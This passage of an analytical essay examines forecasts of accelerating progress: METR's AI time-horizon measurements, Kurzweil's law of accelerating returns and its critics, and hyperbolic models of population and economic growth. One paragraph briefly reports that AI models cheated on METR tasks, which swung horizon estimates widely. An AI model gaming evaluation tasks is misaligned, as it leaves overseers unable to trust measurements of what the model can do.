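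1. The team assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest ask which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. One of the hardest is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes eight hours.
2. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, for 2,529 hours in total. The average time of the successful attempts (the geometric mean) became the length of the task, and researchers estimated the rest.
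3. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times.
4. For each model, the team fitted an S-shaped curve to its success rate: p = σ(β(log h − log t)). Here t is the length of the task, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β now sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the model succeeds half the time, so h is its "50% time horizon".

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

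OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3 (April 2025) had one of 110 minutes. Across the models in between, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same pace. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that, at this pace, AI can do with 80% reliability what it could do with 50% reliability about 14 months earlier.

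In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and found faster growth in time horizons in recent years. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

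| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, models from 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Part of the apparent speed-up in January came from the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old task suite and 131 days with the new one. Still, forecasters who relied on the older, slower trend have been wrong. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours, though with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

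That interval is so wide because the test had few tasks hard enough to measure the best models. METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and by May it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The estimates also depended on how METR treated cheating. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR endorsed none of the three figures. The November suite has longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates.

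These problems affect the level of the curve much more than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, treating the human completion times as uncertain, and found that errors of a plausible size could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One possible bias remains untested. If METR assigned its strongest professionals to the hardest tasks, their times would understate how long an ordinary expert would need, and the slope could be wrong too.

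Equal steps on the chart also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each task was for AI models and compared this with how long it took humans. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that took humans 2 minutes and those that took 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but their finding makes it harder to say what is doubling, much as with Elo ratings in chess.

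The more serious doubt is whether the trend carries over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers. Developers can most easily train their models on tasks of this kind, and results on other tasks are worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 came close on the design task, where every model had been clearly inadequate a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of its employees.

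In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated time horizons from figures on internal work from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At 80% reliability, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

Some of this gap may depend on whose working time is used to measure a task's length. When Kwa and colleagues tested AI on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it, and the AI performed as the contractors' times would predict. If the companies based their task times on experienced staff, that alone could explain much of the gap. A constant gap would only delay the trend. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, even a 40-fold gap would delay it by only about 19 months.

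But Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart implied. This conflicts with the original study, in which performance on messier tasks was lower but improved at a similar rate. Naam's evidence comes from real work but covers only a few months, and he had to convert scores from a different index to make the comparison. The original study covers a longer period, but a program could still score its messier tasks.

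Extrapolations are very sensitive to the choice of slope. Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon is instead 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches 167 hours in mid-2027. The faster rate is estimated from only a few years of data, and Farmer and Lafond's second term adds the most error when the data cover a short period.

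Effort has been rising here too. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The horizon grew 3.4-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, so the computing power behind each doubling was also growing exponentially.

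## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Individual technologies eventually stop improving exponentially, and Ray Kurzweil agrees that they do. His law of accelerating returns concerns the whole succession of technologies. When one levels off, he argues, another takes over, and the overall rate of progress keeps rising. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, set out the argument, and his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) expanded it:

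1. Evolution uses the products of each stage to create the next. Engineers, for example, design new computers with the help of existing ones.
2. Each stage therefore goes faster than the one before, and the rate of progress rises exponentially.
3. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on developing it, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.
4. Any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve.
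5. As one method nears its limit, innovators find another, and the series of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential.
6. Matter and energy set ultimate limits, but technology will not come near them this century.

Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he thinks the same law has operated since life began. Primitive cells took billions of years to evolve, the major animal body plans tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands.

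Kurzweil's best evidence for the fifth step is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, which shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The earliest machines were electromechanical calculators, and later ones used relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and then integrated circuits. Speed per dollar improved at an increasing rate through all four changes of technology. By his figures, it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

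Four successful changes of technology in one industry are only weak evidence that a fifth will follow. Jets replaced propellers when propellers reached their limit, but nothing faster has replaced the jet airliner. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace flat silicon chips by 2019. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, but nanotubes have not replaced silicon.

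### Where the double exponential comes from

The 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a speed proportional to power:

- V = c₁ × W
- dW/dt = c₂ × V

Together these give dW/dt = k × W, where k = c₁c₂. Knowledge therefore grows exponentially, and so does computing power. Kurzweil then adds spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially at a rate g. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to all the computing that people do, N × V, so that

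dW/dt = k × e^(gt) × W.

The percentage growth rate, k × e^(gt), rises exponentially, so the solution is a double exponential, W = W₀ × exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]. Kurzweil mistakenly printed a formula that simplifies to an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises only linearly. The mistake doesn't affect his conclusion, because his assumptions do lead to a double exponential.

The quantity stays finite at every date, as Kurzweil intended. He described the Singularity as the nearly vertical phase of growth, when technology only appears to grow infinitely fast.

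The weak point in Kurzweil's argument for double exponential growth is the assumption that a given level of spending on computers always adds the same percentage to knowledge each year, however much people already know. In the model of Bloom and colleagues, this means that β, which measures how quickly further progress gets harder, is zero. They estimate β at about 0.2 for computer chips, the industry Kurzweil was modelling, and any value above zero leaves only ordinary exponential growth.

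He also fitted a formula to his data, and this one can be tested. It gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys as

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

The doubling time in this formula falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and about eight months in 2045. Kurzweil estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection) and concluded that $1,000 would buy this much computing power around 2023.

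Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, released in late 2022 for $1,599, performs about 83 trillion standard 32-bit operations a second, or about 660 trillion less precise 8-bit ones. Per $1,000, that is about 400 times less computing power than Kurzweil predicted if measured in 32-bit operations, and 50 times less if measured in 8-bit ones. Starting from his own figure for 2000, computing power per dollar doubled every 1.3 to 1.6 years, so progress was slower than in the 1990s, although he expected it to be faster. His defenders can point out that estimates of the brain's capacity vary widely. In 2006 he gave a range that started at 10^14 operations a second, which the card exceeds in 8-bit operations. That lower figure would make his predicted date correct, but it doesn't change the fact that progress failed to accelerate as he expected.

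### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. After one decade it is 2 times the rate of 2000, after two decades 4 times, and after ten decades 1,024 times. If every year counts at the rate reached at the end of its decade, the total is

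10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

Counting each decade at its starting rate gives 10,230 years of progress, and letting the rate rise smoothly gives about 14,800. Kurzweil seems to have used the end-of-decade rates, because he also said that the next century's worth of progress would take only 25 years. At those rates, the first 25 years give 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 years of progress. With a smooth rise, the same progress would take 30 years.

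The unit matters more than the arithmetic, because nobody can measure a year of progress. Kurzweil's evidence for the doubling is his impression of how long it takes for a "paradigm shift", or fundamental change of method, to occur. He put it at a century or two around the year 1000 and a few years around 2000. That amounts to five or six doublings in a thousand years, so the rate of progress could have doubled every decade only in recent times.

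Productivity is the nearest thing to a measure of overall progress, and its growth doesn't fit Kurzweil's law. If the rate of progress had doubled every decade from the 1930s, it would have risen 128-fold by the 2000s, but American productivity growth slowed somewhat over that period. Official statistics undercount improvements in quality, but they would have to miss almost all progress to hide an increase of this size.

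### The milestone chart

*The Singularity Is Near* begins its argument with a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which plots events from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it took to reach the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The events fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

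Kurzweil repeated the exercise with events from many separate lists, using data from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) described how he had collected the data. He grouped 302 events from fifteen timelines into 28 clusters, from the big bang to the internet. Only twelve of the timelines were independent. One had come without dates, so Modis supplied them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and some of the data came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

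The larger problem is that people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Suppose that one important event happens every 25 years, with no acceleration. Two historians, one writing in 2000 and the other in 1500, each list the event from 25 years earlier, then only one event each time the distance into the past doubles.

| Years before the list | List made in 2000 | List made in 1500 | Years to next listed event |
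|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 400 | 100 BC | 800 |
| 800 | 1200 | 700 | 400 |
| 400 | 1600 | 1100 | 200 |
| 200 | 1800 | 1300 | 100 |
| 100 | 1900 | 1400 | 50 |
| 50 | 1950 | 1450 | 25 |
| 25 | 1975 | 1475 | not yet known |

The gap to the next event is always half the distance to the present. Plotted on two logarithmic scales, the gaps form a straight line, and they shrink towards zero at whatever date the historian is writing. Modis's list has much the same pattern. Every gap except the last is between 35% and 75% of the time from the milestone that starts it to 2000.

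Modis raised this possibility himself. A woman had told him that Facebook was as important a milestone as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. He wrote that if importance fades with distance in time, that alone could produce the exponential pattern.

In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum complained that the chart "cheats" by stopping about thirty years before the book came out. When he extended the line to the previous month, it implied that inventions as important as the telephone and the computer should now arrive about a week apart. The rule in the table has the same effect, because two weeks before the present it puts the next event one week away. Drum still thought Kurzweil was right about hardware and intelligent machines.

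In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium in 2006, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that anyone who had drawn the chart in 1800, or when cities first appeared, would have found the singularity arriving at that moment. He also observed that an exponential curve on linear axes seems to turn vertical near the right-hand edge of the chart. If the curve is extended by ten years and redrawn, the old vertical stretch looks flat and a new one appears.

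Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered both critics. He called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because the chart's logarithmic scale measures time before the present, so a line on it cannot be extended into the future. He said the chart shows only that change has accelerated in the past. He agreed with Kelly that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but argued that its consequences differ from point to point. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the early internet grew from 10,000 to 80,000 computers, but the same eightfold growth from 10 million to 80 million later changed how people lived.

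Kurzweil's reply to Kelly is good, but it makes the Singularity's date depend on what level of technology counts as transformative, which he had to choose. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces the 2045 date to his forecast that the computing capacity built each year would by then be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He ruled out the early 2030s because the expansion would not yet be profound enough. If he had chosen a million times instead, the 2001 price formula would move the date only about seven years earlier. The threshold therefore affects his dates fairly little, much less than the growth rate does.

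Kurzweil's reply to Drum concedes more than he acknowledged. If the chart cannot support a forecast, it cannot serve as a countdown. It cannot reliably measure past acceleration either, because the lists of milestones behind it may reflect what their compilers remembered. Some of the acceleration is certainly real, though the lists cannot show how much. Archaeologists have found stone tools from many periods, and their design hardly changed for hundreds of thousands of years at a time, so the slow pace of the Stone Age is not just a gap in the record.

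### Modis's case for S-curves

Modis rejected Kurzweil's use of his data. He argued that in nature "there are no exponentials", only the early parts of S-curves, and he estimated how much further such curves can rise. An exponential exceeds its S-curve by 15%, enough for most people to notice, when growth has reached about 13% of its ceiling, so the ceiling is only about seven times higher. He also looked at cases in which growth had begun to transform society, such as American oil in the early 1930s, when cars had almost replaced horses. There the ceiling was about fourteen times higher. He concluded that seven- or fourteenfold growth is too little for a singularity.

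Kurzweil had already answered that Modis's rule applies to single methods, while the chain of methods continues. Modis replied that chains saturate too, since successive S-curves often fit inside a larger one. Italy's railways, for example, spread in three waves, and the chemical elements were discovered in four. Data collected while growth is still fast cannot settle whether the chain will saturate, because the larger curve also looks exponential at first. Modis gives no physical reason why the larger curve's ceiling should be close for computing. Kurzweil offers a physical argument that it is distant, but the physical possibility of better computers doesn't guarantee that anyone will find out how to build them or pay for them.

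Modis made his own forecasts, and several have failed badly. He wrote that internet use had already reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, that it would not go much above 67% in the European Union, and that in the rest of the world it would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years. By 2025 more than nine in ten people in the United States and the European Union were online, as were about three quarters of people worldwide. Modis had allowed for a later wave of growth in poorer countries, but expected about a decade of slow growth first.

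He also thought the number of transistors on a processor would grow at most another eightfold. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012, which he cited as evidence of the slowdown, had 3.1 billion. Nine years later, Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion on a smaller piece of silicon. Annual American oil output, another of his examples, roughly doubled between 2012 and 2024 because of fracking. In each case Modis fitted a ceiling to growth that had slowed or seemed about to slow, and a new method or new users then raised that ceiling, as one would expect from Kurzweil's fifth step.

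Modis argued more successfully against extrapolating his own milestones exponentially. An exponential curve fitted to them put the next two in 2009 and 2015, with new ones arriving every six days by 2022. An S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078. In 2012 he saw no candidate for a milestone since the internet. Conversational AI, which reached the public in 2022, is an obvious candidate now. If it counts, it came thirteen years after the exponential curve's date for the next milestone and eleven years before the S-curve's.

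### Korotayev's turning point

Kurzweil calls the acceleration in these lists exponential, but a straight line on the milestone chart indicates hyperbolic growth. If the gap between events is proportional to the time left before some date, the rate of events becomes infinite at that date. The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev pointed this out in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). He was surprised that Kurzweil had missed it, since *The Singularity Is Near* uses a hyperbola a few pages later to explain the word "singularity".

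Korotayev took the 27 of Modis's milestones that Kurzweil had used, and calculated the rate at each one as 1 divided by the number of years to the next. The formula that fits best is

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year).

This gives about one milestone per century around 1829 and one per thousand years around AD 29. The fit is extremely close, with an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be perfect. Korotayev then repeated the analysis with a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" by the physicist Alexander Panov, who had worked independently in Moscow and used none of Modis's sources. Many of the events differ from those on Modis's list, but the best-fitting formula was almost the same, with a constant of 1.886 and a singularity in 2027.

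Korotayev doesn't expect progress to become infinitely fast. He notes that a similar formula described world population until the early 1970s, when its growth began to slow, decades before the date at which the formula reaches infinity. He therefore interprets 2027 or 2029 as a sign that the long acceleration is ending, and thinks the slowdown has already begun.

The agreement between the two lists impressed him most, but the invented lists above suggest a more ordinary explanation. If each gap is half the distance to the present, the rate is exactly 2 divided by that distance, and Korotayev's constants are 2.1 and 1.9. Modis and Panov used different sources, but they published within about two years of each other and may have shared the habit of remembering recent history in finer detail. However, if memory alone explained the pattern, the singularity would fall at about 2000, when they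 made their lists, rather than nearly thirty years later. But Panov's own method had given 2004 for the same list, so the date seems to depend heavily on the method.

For December 2026, the formula gives about one milestone a year, each on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but few people would say that the world is changing that fast. Korotayev is right that the hyperbola has to fail, but growth could then level off, continue at a steady percentage, or keep accelerating more gently. The case for a general slowdown rests largely on the comparison with population.

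### The forecasting record

Unlike most futurists, Kurzweil has published many predictions with dates. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019 and 2029. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that, by his own count, the book made 108 predictions for 2009. He judged 89 of them "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", a success rate of 94%.

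Independent judges were much less generous. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them, each working through the list in a different random order. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that slightly under a third of the ratings were "true", about a third were "false" and the rest fell in between.

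Some of the gap comes from how generously one reads the wording. Kurzweil predicted that people would typically carry at least a dozen computers, and he defended this partly by counting every core of a processor as a computer. Other predictions were plainly wrong, such as that computers would "disappear" by 2009 as glasses and contact lenses projected images directly onto the retina.

Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 ratings on a five-point scale. They rated about 12% of the statements true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 50% false, and could not decide on 10%. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of them false. Predictions about virtual reality did especially badly.

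A drop from about 30% to 12% over ten extra years would be expected if Kurzweil was too optimistic about speed, since a forecaster who expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does will be ten years out after ten years and twenty years out after twenty. But the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and local roads would still be conventional. Only the second statement was true, so a bad prediction counted as one right out of two. Armstrong suspected that most people's 1999 predictions for 2019 would have been much worse.

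Kurzweil's most important predictions are about years still to come. According to a critical book chapter, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has often given 2029 as the year when AI will match people at everything they do. In late 2026 the best systems can finish software work that would take a skilled person a week, but they fell short in Hong's test on a research institute's own tasks, and robots remain far behind people at most physical jobs. The prediction may well fail if read literally, but 2029 looks plausible for work at a computer, which very few experts would have said in 1999.

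Kurzweil predicts that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. This depends on technology that has advanced more slowly than he expected. In 2001 he expected robots the size of blood cells to be scanning brains from the inside by 2030, but nothing close to this exists. Current brain implants help small numbers of paralysed patients move a cursor or speak.

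Sceptics have a poor record too. Kurzweil often cites the critics of the Human Genome Project, who calculated from the scanning speeds of the time that it would take thousands of years. The project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. Modis thought computing would fall far short of Kurzweil's ultimate forecasts, mostly because people would no longer want so much of it, just as they had stopped asking for faster cars. AI companies have since bought far more computing power every year.

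If AI does match people at every task in 2029, Kurzweil's forecast would be a remarkable success but only weak evidence for the law, because a prediction can come true for the wrong reason. For example, he predicted that by 2019 most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would take place remotely. Both predictions were false in 2019 and true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic.

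AI has also developed differently from how Kurzweil expected. He thought cheap hardware would supply the computing power for human-level AI, and that the most compelling way to get the software was to scan the human brain and copy its design. Hardware got cheaper more slowly than his formula predicted, and companies made up the difference by spending far more. The software came mainly from training neural networks on huge amounts of text, which Kurzweil partly anticipated, since the 2001 essay also mentions neural networks that would learn by reading. Still, if his date turns out right, it will be partly because two errors cancelled out.

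Other people reached similar dates without the law. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030, for instance, rested mainly on the trend in hardware. The law covers all of technology, while a success in 2029 would concern only the part in which investment has grown fastest. Kurzweil's predictions for nanotechnology and virtual reality come from the same law and have been much less accurate. A proper test would require choosing a wide range of technologies in advance, agreeing on how to measure each one, and checking whether their rates of improvement rise from decade to decade. For computing power per dollar, the measure Kurzweil preferred, the rate has fallen since 2000.

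## Faster-than-exponential growth in population and the economy

Population and economic output both grew at a rising percentage rate over much of recorded history, and this growth is the strongest historical evidence for the assumption of acceleration. Estimates of both are uncertain, but unlike lists of milestones, they don't depend on what compilers remember or which events they think mattered.

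### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets larger, because its members compete for food, and this produces an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate more effectively against nature, so its percentage growth rate may rise with its size:

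growth rate of N = a × N^(1/k),

where N is the population and a and k are constants. Any positive k makes the growth hyperbolic. They fitted the solution to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

The fitted value of the exponent k is 0.99, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population. The formula differed from the historical estimates by about 7% on average, and the date at which it becomes infinite had a margin of error of plus or minus 5.5 years.

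At the start of 1960, 66.87 years remained. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 1.79 × 10^11 by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion people, close to the actual 3.0 billion. At the start of 2025, 1.87 years remained, and the formula gives 96 billion people, almost twelve times the actual population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
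| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The choice of Friday, 13 November 2026 was partly a joke. The fitted date falls in the middle of that month, but 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and a margin of error spanning eleven years is too wide to identify a single day. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen made both points to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, which Newsweek published on that day. The formula is wrong even allowing for the margin of error. If the population were to become infinite in mid-2032, at the late end of the range, the formula would still give about 25 billion people for 2025.

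The date when the formula stopped fitting depends on whether one compares growth rates or population sizes. The actual growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then declined, while the formula's rate kept rising, from 1.7% in 1970 to 2.1% in 1980 and 3.7% in 2000. The two rates crossed in the mid-1970s. The actual population had been more than a tenth above the curve, so for two decades the slowdown in growth brought it closer to the formula. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula became less accurate only from around 1993, about when the curve overtook the actual population.

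The cause was a fall in births, from an average of about five children per woman in 1960 to a little over two now. Von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended almost exactly this. They knew that the population could not become infinite, and they wrote that people's great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be "squeezed to death" unless families shrank to just over two children. They expected this to require a deliberate mechanism of control, but in most countries parents made the change without one.

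### Population since 10,000 BCE

Von Foerster and his colleagues described two thousand years of population growth with a single hyperbola. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, tested this on estimates that go back to 10,000 BCE. The test relies on the fact that if population, N, is inversely proportional to the years remaining before the singularity, then 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity.

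The line is straight only from about 1700 to 2000. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE the population grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then accelerated gently, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the year 3130. Around 1693 the growth rate roughly quadrupled, and the population moved onto a much steeper hyperbola with a singularity in 2030. If it had stayed on the earlier curve, there would be about 0.8 billion people today.

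Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Atmospheric carbon dioxide did rise in proportion to the population between 1700 and 2000, but coal did little to speed up the world economy before the nineteenth century, so it cannot easily explain a break that began around 1700.

After 2000 the line bends away from zero. Yakovenko modelled the bend with a formula borrowed from quantum physics, which replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko's peak already looks too low, because UN projections put the population at about 8.3 billion in 2026. His formula is also symmetrical around the peak, so it predicts that the population will fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. For that to happen, deaths would have to exceed births by an average of about 75 million a year, whereas births now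 exceed deaths by about 70 million. Yakovenko allows that the decline could come a decade or two later, and says this would hardly matter on the scale of human history. But it would matter a good deal for the forecast, because the earlier hyperbola doesn't determine the shape of the curve once growth departs from it.

### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for hyperbolic growth in 1993. A simple version runs as follows:

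1. Before industry, most people lived near subsistence. When better technology produced more food, more children survived, until income per person was back where it had started.
2. Land was limited, so doubling the number of people on it less than doubled the harvest. Suppose that output equals A × P^(2/3) × land^(1/3), where A is the level of technology and P the population. For income per person to stay constant, P must then rise in proportion to A³.
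3. Each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, and everyone can use the idea once someone has had it. The percentage growth rate of A is therefore proportional to P.
4. The growth rate of the population is then proportional to the population too, as von Foerster and his colleagues had found.

The third step assumes that ideas do not get harder to find. Adding β, Bloom and colleagues' measure of how much harder they get, makes the growth rate of A proportional to P × A^(−β), and the growth rate of the population proportional to P^(1 − β/3). Growth then accelerates only if β is below 3. For computer chips β is far below 3, but for the American economy as a whole it is about 3, which would give exponential or nearly exponential growth. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) also found that, given recent data on a key parameter, Kremer's model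 may no longer predict hyperbolic growth. Still, an estimate of β from modern laboratories may be a poor guide to how medieval farmers improved their ploughs.

The loop depends on people having more children as their incomes rise, and in the twentieth century people in richer countries stopped doing so. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, summarises the economist Oded Galor's explanation. Parents choose between having many children and having a few and educating them well. Once technology changes fast enough, education pays so much better that they choose fewer children. If Galor is right, faster technological change helped to end the acceleration in growth.

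If the population is constant, A can at best grow at a constant rate, and moving a larger share of people into research only postpones a slowdown. AI systems that could do the research would restore the feedback loop, because a richer economy could build more of them.

### Separate eras or one accelerating trend

In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson instead interpreted the same history as three eras of exponential growth in the world economy, based on hunting, farming and industry. In his account, each new way of life started too small to affect total output, grew much faster than the old one and eventually dominated the economy. He estimated that the economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and that industry was heading towards a doubling time of 6.3 years.

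Each era thus grew between 140 and 250 times faster than the one before. If growth sped up that much again from a doubling time of 6.3 years, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson took this as weak evidence that a new era could begin within a century. But growth never got near a 6.3-year doubling time. The world economy doubled roughly every 15 years after the Second World War, according to Hanson's figures, quoted in Afflictor's *Are We Nearing A Dramatic Moment In Economic History?*. At its recent growth of about 3% a year, it doubles every 23 years.

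AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that the growth forecast depends on whether history is a series of eras or a single trend. If it is a series of eras, the growth rate should stay fairly steady until a new era begins, and growth in that era might be far faster. If it is a continuous hyperbola, the growth rate should already be rising.

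David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built the most careful version of the continuous trend. He modelled gross world product, the total output of the world economy, as

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B, plus random shocks,

where Y is output and s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is any higher. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BCE. Earlier curve-fitters had treated the shocks as errors of measurement around a fixed curve. In Roodman's model a shock changes the size of the economy and therefore all its later growth, so luck can move an industrial revolution by thousands of years. When he restarted the fitted model from 10,000 BCE, growth took off before AD 1 in about a quarter of the runs.

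Starting from 2019 output, Roodman's model makes an explosion practically certain, with a median date of 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* notes that the model also gives a 50% chance of annual growth of at least 30% by 2043. Roodman (2026) kept the median date of 2047.

The date is so early because the model implies faster growth than the world economy had in 2019. By a rough calculation, an economy growing at rate g without shocks reaches infinity after 1/(B × g) years. An explosion 28 years after 2019 would require growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but actual growth was about 3%. At 3%, the explosion would take about 61 years and come around 2080. The model fits most of its data well, but the economy was larger by 1820, and growth has been steadier in recent decades, than it predicted.

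Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally. When he let the economy use up natural resources, output no longer became infinite, and an explosion could turn into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy tends towards instability, and that the steady growth of the last century or so may be the exception. One argument for this is that steady exponential growth requires B to be exactly zero, and growth theory offers no strong reason why it should be. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that growth models in which ideas come from people are consistent with the absence of acceleration since about 1880, but still imply acceleration wherever extra output produces extra people.

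### Whether the ancient data can decide

Garfinkel objected that nobody knows enough about ancient growth to tell these accounts apart. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC, for example, trace back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population differed by up to 15%. Garfinkel ran a regression on the standard population estimates up to 1700 to find how the growth rate depends on population. The exponent was between about −0.2 and 0.5, where 0 means exponential growth and 1 is Kremer's value. He gave the result little weight because the data are so poor.

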